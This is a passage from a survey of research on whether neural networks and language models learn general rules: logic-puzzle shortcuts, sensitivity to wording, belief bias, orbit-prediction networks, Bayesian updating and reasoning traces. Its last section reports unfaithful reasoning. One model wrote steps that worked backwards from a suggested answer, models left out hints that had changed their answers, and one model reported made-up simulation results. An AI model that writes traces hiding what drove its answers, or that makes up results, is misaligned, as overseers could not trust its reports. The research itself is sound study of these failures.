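| 8 layers, edited twins only | 55.7 | 58.2 |
| 8 layers, full view and written deductions | 98.4 | 81.0 |
| 8 layers, all three changes | 98.4 | 85.7 |
| 128 layers, all three changes | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Weakening the shortcuts was not enough to make the network learn the rule. Accuracy on the training distribution fell almost to chance, apparently because the network had relied on the shortcuts and found nothing to replace them. The largest improvement came with the shortcuts still in the data, once the network had access to the whole puzzle and was trained to write deductions. The difficulty of finding the rule may therefore have been as much of an obstacle in 2022 as the presence of shortcuts.

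The 128-layer network is a clear counterexample to the most general part of the 2022 conclusion, in which Zhang and colleagues wrote that a model trained on one distribution fails almost inevitably on a different one. It also scored 100.0% on the altered label-priority puzzles that BERT had failed. But it had more help than BERT, because Vompa and Tammet tagged every property in the input as belonging to a fact, an if-part, a then-part or the question, and the written deductions showed chaining step by step. Without the written deductions, a 32-layer network that had the other two changes reached only 61.6% on label-priority puzzles. The evidence still largely supports the narrower claim that a network trained only on puzzles and answers tends to learn something other than chaining.

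Even the 128-layer network makes errors in chaining, scoring 78.0% on label-priority puzzles with up to 60 properties and depths of 7 to 12. A shortage of layers can't explain these errors, since the hand-built design needs only fourteen layers for twelve rounds. Evidence from inside the networks suggests that they don't always use the same method. An evaluator should therefore call the 128-layer network reliable up to depth 6 but not assume that its pattern is valid.

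Vompa and Tammet also tested openly available language models with about 30 billion weights, which they had not trained on these puzzles. When the models had to answer directly, accuracy on label-priority puzzles was close to 50% from depth 2 onwards. When they could write out steps, Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored over 90% on both collections, and the large gap between collections seen with BERT mostly disappeared. The prompt helped by describing forward chaining and giving an example of a step. The result therefore shows that Qwen 3 can follow the method quite reliably when someone explains it, but is weaker evidence of what the model would do without that explanation.

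### Training on short puzzles for long ones

A network that has learned a general way of chaining should be able to use it on puzzles longer than those in training. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026) reports that networks rewarded only for the right final answer did well on puzzles harder than any in the reward training, provided that this training included simple ones. Without simple examples, the networks failed to generalise. The choice of data thus affects which pattern a network learns, as it did for BERT, but here a suitable choice led to a pattern that worked beyond the training range.

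*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* measures how much training a language model needs as proofs get longer. The computation required grows as a power of the proof depth, *D*^γ, where γ rises from 1.05 for the simplest logic to 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth therefore takes about twice as much computation for the simplest logic and six times as much for the richest. Longer proofs have more steps to write, which could account for the doubling. The sixfold increase is harder to explain if a model learns a rule once and then simply applies it more often. Still, it suggests that longer reasoning in these logics takes much more computation to learn but remains possible.

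A language model that succeeds on long arguments may still fail on their parts. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) finds that language models are reasonably good at repeating steps in syllogistic logic but struggle to extract basic rules from complex arguments and apply them to simpler ones. A theorem prover wouldn't have this difficulty because its program lists the basic rules separately.

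### The same puzzle in different words

SimpleLogic uses fixed sentence patterns and adjectives whose meanings don't affect the answer. Zhang and colleagues expected that varied wording and background knowledge could make statistical shortcuts stronger. Later researchers have tested both, usually with models trained on enormous collections of text rather than on one kind of puzzle.

In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) keep each puzzle's facts and question but replace its conditionals with logically equivalent statements. For example, "If Alice is kind, she is happy" can become "Alice is not kind, or she is happy". They also add double negations and use De Morgan's laws, one of which turns "not both kind and brave" into "not kind or not brave". In the mixed version, a program chooses one of these changes at random for each step of the proof.

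The models tested were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B, all from 2025. Accuracy dropped by up to 20 percentage points on the mixed version, and between 21.1% and 37.5% of the answers changed. When Qwen3-Next ran twice on the original puzzles, only 2.6% of its answers changed. Explaining the equivalences in the prompt raised Gemini's accuracy from 67.7% to 70.4% and lowered Qwen3-Next's from 66.9% to 66.1%. As with Carroll's Tortoise, adding a rule as one more sentence did little to make these two models disposed to follow it.

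Liu and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise logical equivalence, and reject the explanation that the new wording is just harder. Their main evidence is a comparison between two rewritten versions of similar difficulty. For o3, 12.5% of answers went from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right. They say harder wording would mostly have turned right answers into wrong ones. But if the two versions are equally hard, random slips would also produce about as many changes in each direction. They can't rule this out with their figure for random variation, because they measured it on the original puzzles, where slips are probably rarer. Running each rewritten puzzle several times would help distinguish the explanations.

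Inferring "Alice is happy" from "Alice is kind" and "Alice is not kind, or she is happy" is a step of disjunctive syllogism, and a system could follow modus ponens faithfully and still do this badly. The results are therefore better evidence that a model lacks a general grasp of logic than that it fails to grasp any particular rule. It hardly matters to a user which explanation is right, because a model whose answers depend this much on phrasing is reliable only for the phrasings someone has tested.

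### Conclusions that conflict with belief

Changing what an argument is about can also affect whether a model accepts it. People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. They may reject "All mammals can fly; whales are mammals; so whales can fly", which is valid but has a false conclusion, and accept "All roses need water; all tulips need water; so some flowers are red", which is invalid but has a true one. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes several studies that found the same tendency in language models. One of them extended the finding from syllogisms to various rules of propositional logic.

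A test from December 2025 compared 14 models on syllogisms where logic and intuition agree and on others where they conflict. A model that went only by intuition would get everything right in the first group and everything wrong in the second. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) gives these accuracies, among others, in per cent:

| Model | Logic and intuition agree | Logic and intuition conflict |
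|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 |

The average gap over all 14 models was 10.8 points. Llama 3.2 3B did worse than chance when logic and intuition conflicted, so intuition must have influenced many of its answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B the gap was almost zero, which is good evidence that how they judge syllogisms depends very little on the subject. Size doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B.

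In *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results with Japanese syllogisms whose conclusions conflict with common beliefs. Qwen3-32B scored about 99% and GPT-5-mini up to 99.7%, compared with around 80% for the older GPT-4o. The researchers attribute the improvement to training that targets reasoning. Such training can't be sufficient, because Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking had it too and still showed a gap of 28 points in the December test. The syllogisms are also all valid, so a model that accepted every argument would score 100%.

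A 2026 competition avoided this problem. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that the competition's 960 syllogisms were divided evenly into four groups: valid and believable, valid and unbelievable, invalid and believable, and invalid and unbelievable. A system that accepted every syllogism would be right only 50% of the time, as would one that judged by believability alone. The scoring formula also reduced a system's accuracy score if its performance depended on believability.

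## Experiments on physical laws and probabilistic inference

Many useful inferences are not deductive, and an accurate network might be making them by any of several good methods. Predicting the orbits of planets is an example. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict positions very precisely. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them. The same force explains the tides and the fall of an apple. For a single planet and its star, both methods give the same positions, so a network's accuracy on such orbits can't show whether it fits ellipses, calculates forces or does something else.

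Researchers studying logic puzzles could detect a shortcut by changing the data until the shortcut gave wrong answers. This test doesn't work when the shortcut and the physical law both predict every orbit correctly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network on orbits, trained it further on new tasks, and examined how it generalised.

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. The simulation followed Newton's laws but left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that a position became a pair of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 billion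 tokens to predict the next one. It had 109 million weights. On new solar systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues test whether a network's inductive bias, which selects among functions that fit the data, matches a world model. By a world model they mean a rule that assigns a state to each input. In the board game Othello, for example, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the board they lead to. The test works like this:

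1. Toss a coin for each board to label it 0 or 1, so that the label depends only on the board.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network, which means training it further, on 100 games with these labels.
3. Record the labels it predicts for other games.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses and a fresh copy until there are 100 fine-tuned networks.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of games across all 100 networks.

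If a board was not among the examples, neither label is the correct one, because only a coin toss decides it. The probe therefore measures consistency instead of accuracy. If *m* is a fine-tuned network and *x* and *x′* are two games, the scores are

- respecting state: Pr[ *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x′*) ] when the games lead to the same board;
- distinguishing state: Pr[ *m*(*x*) ≠ *m*(*x′*) ] when they lead to different boards.

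Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 0 means an uninformative network and 1 means a perfect one. Both scores are necessary because a network that outputs 0 for every game respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish between different states.

In Newton's theory, an orbit's state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which vary continuously. The researchers used linear functions of this state as the made-up tasks and compared the network with an ideal learner that received the state directly. If the network had generalised from the state, it would have given similar answers for two orbits whenever the ideal learner did. Instead, it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

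### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its star. Newton's law gives this force as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and the network predicted it poorly at the other points.

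They then fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems yielded five different formulas, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). None of the five uses both masses and the distance, and three leave out the distance. The ideal learner's predictions led to Newton's law every time.

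Vafa and colleagues probably read too much into the formulas when they say that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, so if the predictions consist largely of errors, it will fit the errors and give a new formula for each sample. The experiment does show that fine-tuning failed to produce Newton's law, even though the network had trained on billions of tokens of data consistent with it. The researchers also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses, and made the extrapolation easier by including part of each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, but the results were still poor.

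A more serious limitation is that the probe tests what a network learns from further training. A network could calculate forces to predict positions but not use them when it is trained on 100 examples of another task. The result is therefore better evidence about how far to trust the network on new problems in mechanics than about how it predicts orbits.

### Othello and a walk along a line

Vafa and colleagues applied the same probe to two simpler worlds. In one, called the lattice, a walker moves left or right or stays put on a line of up to five positions, and the state is its current position. The other is Othello, with 20 million games for training. They tested transformers and networks such as LSTM and Mamba, which read a sequence in order and keep a running memory. The table compares networks first trained to predict the next move with networks that began the probe with random weights.

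| Network | Lattice: respects state | Lattice: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba, untrained | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
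| Mamba, pretrained | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Learning to predict moves on the lattice mostly helped, though the scores fell as the lattice got longer. After training on millions of Othello games, the transformer was no better at treating identical boards alike and clearly worse at telling different boards apart, even though about 90% of its top predictions were legal moves.

One explanation is that the pretrained networks group boards by which moves are legal next. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and training to predict the next move does little to make a network distinguish them. To test this, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a Mamba network to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the resulting board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. In a second test, which compared pairs of different boards, all the networks were significantly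 more likely to give the same answer for both boards if the two had the same legal moves.

The Mamba network must retain more than this, because two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, and the network has only its running memory to tell them apart. It probably stores the rest of the board to some extent, but that information has little influence on what the network learns next. This matters in practice because the networks that did better on the probe also did better when the researchers fine-tuned them on real questions about the board, such as which player had more pieces.

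The probe can only test a world model that somebody has thought of. A low score rules out one candidate, and researchers then have to guess another, as they did with legal moves.

### Coordinates, noise and memory

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the orbit network's failure to specific design choices. One was the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with its own random list of numbers, so the lists for two neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than those for any other two, and the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's team had released and looked for a direction along which the lists lined up with the true coordinates. The best fit had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. It is hard to see how a network could calculate the inverse square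 of a distance from coordinates this blurred, although the network might store them in a more complicated way that this test would miss.

More data and fewer bins both improve the map. In a toy version where points move back and forth on a line, Liu and colleagues' formula implies that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

The alternative to bins is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues found that this worked worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to accumulating errors. When a network continues an orbit from its own predictions, small errors grow until the planet falls into the star or flies off into space. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, it predicted better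 than the best network with bins at every amount of data they tried.

The model still didn't form a precise representation of force until Liu and colleagues also shortened its context window, the number of past positions it can use. If the star's mass and the time between observations never change, Newton's laws determine the next position from the last two. The researchers therefore compared windows of two and 100 positions. They used linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of the values inside a network. The R² figures are approximate.

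| Context window | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse based on 100 points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. A developer who chose between the networks by test error would therefore choose the Keplerian one.

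The Newtonian result is less surprising than it sounds. Over a short interval, force is nearly proportional to the change in velocity, which can be calculated from the last two positions and the next one by adding and subtracting. Any network that accurately predicts the next position from the last two has to compute something close to that change. The task was also easier than the original because it had one planet and a star whose pull was always the same. In Vafa and colleagues' data the stars had different masses, so a window of two positions would have been too short to determine how strongly a star pulls.

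### Whether the architecture or the data fixes the rule

Liu and colleagues used the same kind of orbits for both windows, so the data alone did not determine whether the network came to represent forces or ellipses. The architecture alone does not determine this either. A short window favours calculating a force only because a force produced the orbits, and the same network would learn something else from data with another source. Different orbits could also have ruled out the ellipses. Both teams left out the disturbances that heavy planets cause in one another's orbits. If they had included them, the paths would not have been exact ellipses, and a network that fitted ellipses would have made errors.

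Researchers can build in much more. Vafa and colleagues mention that in 2023 Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from a network whose design already included Newton's laws of motion. That network had less to learn, and much of the justification for its rule would come from the physics built into it. At the other extreme, a general-purpose transformer may learn a collection of separate heuristics. Other researchers have found such collections inside models that do arithmetic.

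A near-perfect score on Newtonian data is thus a poor reason to believe that a network has learned Newton's laws. Whether this matters depends on how the network is used. The ellipses are enough to predict the next position of a planet that keeps circling its star, but they would be useless for a spacecraft that fires its engine midway through its flight.

### Probabilities that fit together

Other learned patterns lead to probabilities, which should at least be coherent. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. If she treats these as fair prices, she will pay 60 cents and 50 cents for two tickets that each pay a dollar if their outcome occurs. She spends $1.10 and gets back $1, so she loses 10 cents whichever outcome occurs. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one exists whenever a person's probabilities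 break the basic laws of probability.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in language models' forecasts of political, economic and other events. They tested three laws with ten scenarios each:

- **Normalisation:** the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to 1.
- **Monotonicity:** a film is at least as likely to get a review score of 90% or more as to get 95% or more.
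- **Extensionality:** two descriptions of the same event get the same probability.

When the models answered each question in a separate chat, more than half the scenarios produced a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and law. When they answered the related questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model.

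Probabilities that add up to 101% allow a Dutch book, so these counts don't show how large the inconsistencies are. The improvement within one conversation is also ambiguous, because a model that has given Brazil 40% and France 35% can make the remaining probabilities add up to 25% without good grounds for the first two figures. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the laws of probability but have no single set of beliefs that persists between chats. The separate chats are the relevant test for someone who asks one question today and a related one tomorrow.

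### Updating on evidence

A system with coherent probabilities can still update them badly when it gets new evidence. The standard for updating them is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased, and the biased coin lands heads 80% of the time. After one head, the products are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the biased one, so the probability that the coin is biased rises from 50% to 0.4/0.65, or about 62%.

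*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with biased coins. The language models began with poor priors but broadly followed Bayes' rule as they received more flips. Their rule of inference was therefore roughly sound, and most of their errors came from the priors, which served as its premises.

Filbry and colleagues set a harder test called ProteinWorld, in which a model must identify an invented protein from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gives the prior probability of each of eight proteins and the exact chance of every result, so there is one correct answer and remembering facts from training doesn't help. Five open models that had to answer immediately all did badly. An exact Bayesian program, which also chose its own experiments, gave the true protein a final probability at least 30 percentage points higher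 than the models did.

Three of the five models could also write out intermediate steps before answering. When they did, they came very close to the correct probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the exact program. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, and the usual method is to simulate many random cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this method but had no way to run a simulation, so it sometimes reported made-up results. Once Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact program. A claim that Gemini "reasons by Bayes' rule" should specify whether it can run code, since its answers in the harder version were unreliable without it.

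### Whether training on correct updating transfers

ProteinWorld provides all the probabilities, but people often expect a model to recognize without being told that a problem calls for updating. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a travel assistant. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the customer wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The 624 simulated customers have different fixed preferences, which the assistant has to infer from their choices.

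A program that applies Bayes' rule exactly was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most language models hardly improved. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%. Human volunteers rose from 39% to 47%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help much. However, these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Filbry and colleagues' results suggest that newer ones might gain more from it.

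Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned some of the models in two ways, using only flights. One group learned from an assistant that always recommended the right flight, and the other from the exact Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses. The table gives Gemma 2 9B's percentage accuracy in the final round.

| Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 37 | 54 |
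| Right answers | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Bayesian guesses | 76 | 66 | 73 |

Bayesian guesses teach a model better than right answers do, even when the guesses are wrong, because they always follow from the evidence so far. In the early rounds, nobody could infer the right answer from the evidence, so a model that learns to produce it is learning to go beyond the evidence.

The improvement carried over to hotels and to real products from an online shop, though fine-tuning directly on shopping worked better. This is good evidence that the model learned more than facts about flights, but weaker evidence that it learned Bayes' rule, since all three tasks involve inferring a customer's fixed preferences from a series of choices. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the transfer as reaching "structurally similar recommendation tasks", which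 seems about right. These results don't show that the training would help with other problems that call for Bayes' rule, such as diagnosing an illness from a series of tests.

In tests with real people as customers, the original models did well from the start but didn't improve with more rounds. Many people want cheap flights, and Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* mentions that untrained models often assume everyone does. Both kinds of fine-tuned model improved over the rounds, and the ones trained on Bayesian guesses did better than the exact Bayesian program. That program assumes that customers always choose according to their preferences, and real customers sometimes don't. Bayes' rule guarantees good conclusions only if its assumptions are good, so an approximate version can be more reliable than the exact one.

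Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined the fine-tuned Gemma models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (October 2026). The model trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the exact program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on right answers. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference, as Bayes' rule requires. Linear probes could recover an estimate of the customer's preferences from the middle layers of both models.

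To find out whether the models used these estimates, Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced some of the models' internal values with values typical of a customer who, for example, strongly preferred low prices. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it shouldn't. The model trained on Bayesian guesses passed 77% of these checks, with the two kinds weighted equally. The other model scored 52%, close to chance, even though its estimates were also readable. In the upper layers of the first model, the preferences were still readable, but changing them no longer steered the recommendation.

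Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the better model is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker, though it acts on its estimates about as well as their quality allows. Their experiment also bears on the orbit networks. The force can be read from a network with a window of two positions, but that doesn't establish that the network uses the force to predict the planet's next position. Testing this would require changing the internal values that represent the force and checking whether the predicted orbit changes accordingly.

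## Written reasoning traces as evidence of the rule being used

Reading a language model's reasoning trace is much easier than changing the model's internal values, but the trace and the answer are both outputs, and the model may not have reached the answer by following the trace. For example, a model that writes "Alice is kind, and if she is kind she is happy, so she is happy" and then answers "yes" seems to have used modus ponens, but it may have reached "yes" another way.

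### Valid traces and faithful traces

A trace is valid if each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. It is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. Suppose the network that counts conditionals also learned to write proofs. Given a puzzle with eighty conditionals, it might write a flawless proof that Alice is happy but answer "yes" because of the count. That trace is valid but unfaithful. If it wrote "There are eighty conditionals, so the answer is yes", the trace would be faithful but invalid.

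A valid trace gives anyone who accepts the premises a reason to accept the conclusion, however the model came to write it. A faithful trace is evidence of which rule the model uses, and therefore of what it will do on other puzzles. Readers can check validity by comparing the trace with the problem, but to check faithfulness they have to look inside the model, or change something and see whether the answer changes.

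In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a valid but unfaithful explanation by Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. They found two calculations running in parallel inside the model. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. But when they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers think it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

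The model wrote that explanation after the answer, so, unlike a trace, it couldn't have influenced the answer. In another of their examples, the model wrote its steps first. It had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the prompt mentioned that a person had worked the problem out and got 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine. The researchers found that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and when they changed the suggested answer, the steps changed to match. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the root, and it reached the right answer whatever the prompt suggested. The same model can therefore write both kinds of trace, and a reader who saw only the text might not be able to tell them apart.

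### Mazes solved with the wrong trace

Most traces are in ordinary language, which makes even their validity hard to check. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this by training networks to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that works like this:

1. Keep a list of open cells, starting with the start cell. Score each one by adding the number of steps taken to reach it to its horizontal and vertical distance from the goal.
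2. Close the open cell with the lowest score, and add its free neighbours to the list.
3. Repeat until the goal is closed, then read off the path.

The trace records every cell that the algorithm opens or closes. A checking program replays the trace and rejects it if, for example, it opens a wall or closes a cell that isn't on the list. The program also rejects a trace that leads to a different path from the network's answer.

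Each network had about 380 million weights and was trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some learned from mazes of branching corridors and others from grids with randomly placed walls. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained networks on swapped traces, pairing each maze and its correct path with the A\* trace of an unrelated maze. The table gives results in per cent for new mazes of the same kind as in training.

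| Mazes | Traces in training | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | None | 10.0 | – |
| Corridors | Correct | 79.9 | 97.7 |
| Corridors | Swapped | 83.3 | 0 |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2 | 81.1 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1 | 0 |

Even networks trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace before a correct path. The paper calls this a pronounced lack of correlation between correct solutions and valid traces. That seems too strong for the corridor network, since 97.7% of its solutions came with a valid trace and a single bad step in a very long trace makes it invalid. But in a smaller experiment with corridors, the share of solved mazes with valid traces fell from 87.9% when A\* needed about as many steps as in training to 51.8% on the hardest mazes.

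More surprisingly, training on the swapped traces raised the share of corridor mazes solved from 10.0% to 83.3%, although the traces contained nothing about the maze in question. These networks must have found the path by some computation that the trace doesn't describe. Writing more text may let a network do more calculation before it answers. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a trace may work like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, and needn't mean anything to a person. Someone who read one of these traces would see a competent A\* search but learn nothing about how the network solved the maze.

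Further training can also weaken the connection. Developers often reward a language model for correct final answers without checking the steps, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained their random-wall network this way, the share of mazes it solved rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Rewarding answers doesn't always have this effect, since the corridor network's share of solutions with valid traces stayed at about 98%.

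The length of a trace can also mislead people, who tend to take a long trace as a sign that a model is working hard on a difficult problem. On corridor mazes, the corridor network wrote longer traces when A\* needed more steps, but on random walls there was no connection between trace length and the number of steps. The network was also given 100 grids where the start and the goal were in open space, which are trivial for A\*. It solved five, and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

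### Word problems with checkable steps

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used artificial school mathematics problems called iGSM. One goes roughly like this. Each manatee has 18 ilea, and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. How many organs are there in a salt marsh? The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. There are 21 manatees in a marsh, and each has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16. The answer is 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

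A program can check every line of a trace written for such a problem. It tests whether each name is defined, each step uses the right quantities, the arithmetic is correct, and the trace ends with the required quantity. It doesn't check how a step combines the quantities, so a few traces pass even though they multiply the wrong pairs.

The researchers trained networks of 124 million weights on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. The table shows the results, in per cent, for the network trained on correct traces. The last two columns are calculated from the counts in the paper.

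| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers that had an invalid trace | Accuracy when the trace was valid | Accuracy when the trace was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 0.5 | 99.5 | 40.8 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 7.5 | 96.0 | 31.6 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 31.6 | 93.7 | 31.8 |

Correct answers almost always came with valid traces on familiar problems, but nearly a third of the correct answers on the hardest problems had invalid ones. Just over half of these invalid traces had sensible notation and correct arithmetic, and a reader could find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem.

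The 31.6% figure looks less alarming alongside the last two columns. Even with 23 operations, an answer with a valid trace was very likely to be right. Answers with invalid traces were right about 32% of the time with either 20 or 23 operations. The share of correct answers that had invalid traces rose between those levels because invalid traces became much more common, with little sign that answers came to depend less on traces.

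Many of the correct answers were also lucky. In one problem, a quantity was 7 more than the number of organs in an owl, but the network added 7 to the number of cells in an owl. Both numbers were zero, so the mistake made no difference. Of the 750 invalid traces with correct answers at 23 operations, 234 contained a harmless substitution like this, and in another 119 a wrong value was later multiplied by zero. We would expect such results if the network follows its own trace and sometimes makes mistakes, in which case the invalid traces would still be faithful.

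Puduppully and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness, so they can't confirm this. They warn that useful reasoning may have occurred inside the network even when the trace is invalid. They also think their figures shouldn't be extended directly to the largest current models, which are far bigger and learn from very different data.

Swapped traces helped these networks much less than they helped the maze solvers. A network trained on swapped traces correctly answered 81.7% of problems in the training range, while a network that wrote no trace answered 87.6%. Both did well mainly on short problems. At 15 operations they scored 19.9% and 24.7%, compared with 98.8% for the network trained on correct traces. Beyond the training range, the network with swapped traces did hardly better than always answering zero, which would be right about 15% of the time. The content of the trace therefore matters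 for long calculations, though people may not be able to read it. The researchers shuffled all the words and symbols in the first 30% of the sentences in each training trace. A network trained on these traces scored 74.9% at 15 operations, even though every trace it wrote began with gibberish and failed the check. The shuffled text still contained the names and numbers, and the network could evidently use them.

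### Whether a tidy trace is evidence of planning

Ye and colleagues had earlier drawn more favourable conclusions from the same kind of problem. Their networks wrote traces with only the calculations needed for the answer, which Ye and colleagues took as evidence that the networks plan ahead.

Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training traces had no unnecessary steps either. When they trained a network on traces that calculated everything in the problem, only 40.2% of its traces at 15 operations had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original network. So the original network avoids unnecessary steps at least partly because it imitates its training traces.

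Every training problem asked about the last quantity in a chain of dependencies, so a network could appear to plan when it was only calculating towards the end of the chain. To tell these two rules apart, the researchers kept the text of each problem but asked about a randomly chosen quantity. In problems with 20 operations, the share of correct solutions that contained unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with more irrelevant information, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the unnecessary steps led towards the answer to the original question.

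The researchers conclude that minimality fails when the question changes. But more than 90% of the correct solutions still had no unnecessary steps, which a network that always calculated to the end of the chain could hardly achieve. The network seems mostly to select the steps the new question needs, with some influence from the old question. This test is better evidence of the rule than the tidy traces were, because the two candidate rules lead to different traces here.

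### Factors that a trace leaves out

Researchers can't check a large model's traces line by line in this way, but they can test whether a trace mentions something known to have affected the answer. They ask a multiple-choice question without and then with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours option C, and look at the cases where the hint changed the answer. A faithful trace should mention the hint. Earlier tests found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it as little as 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

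*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across the set, the models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion in 53.9% of cases and hints that appealed to consistency in 35.5%.

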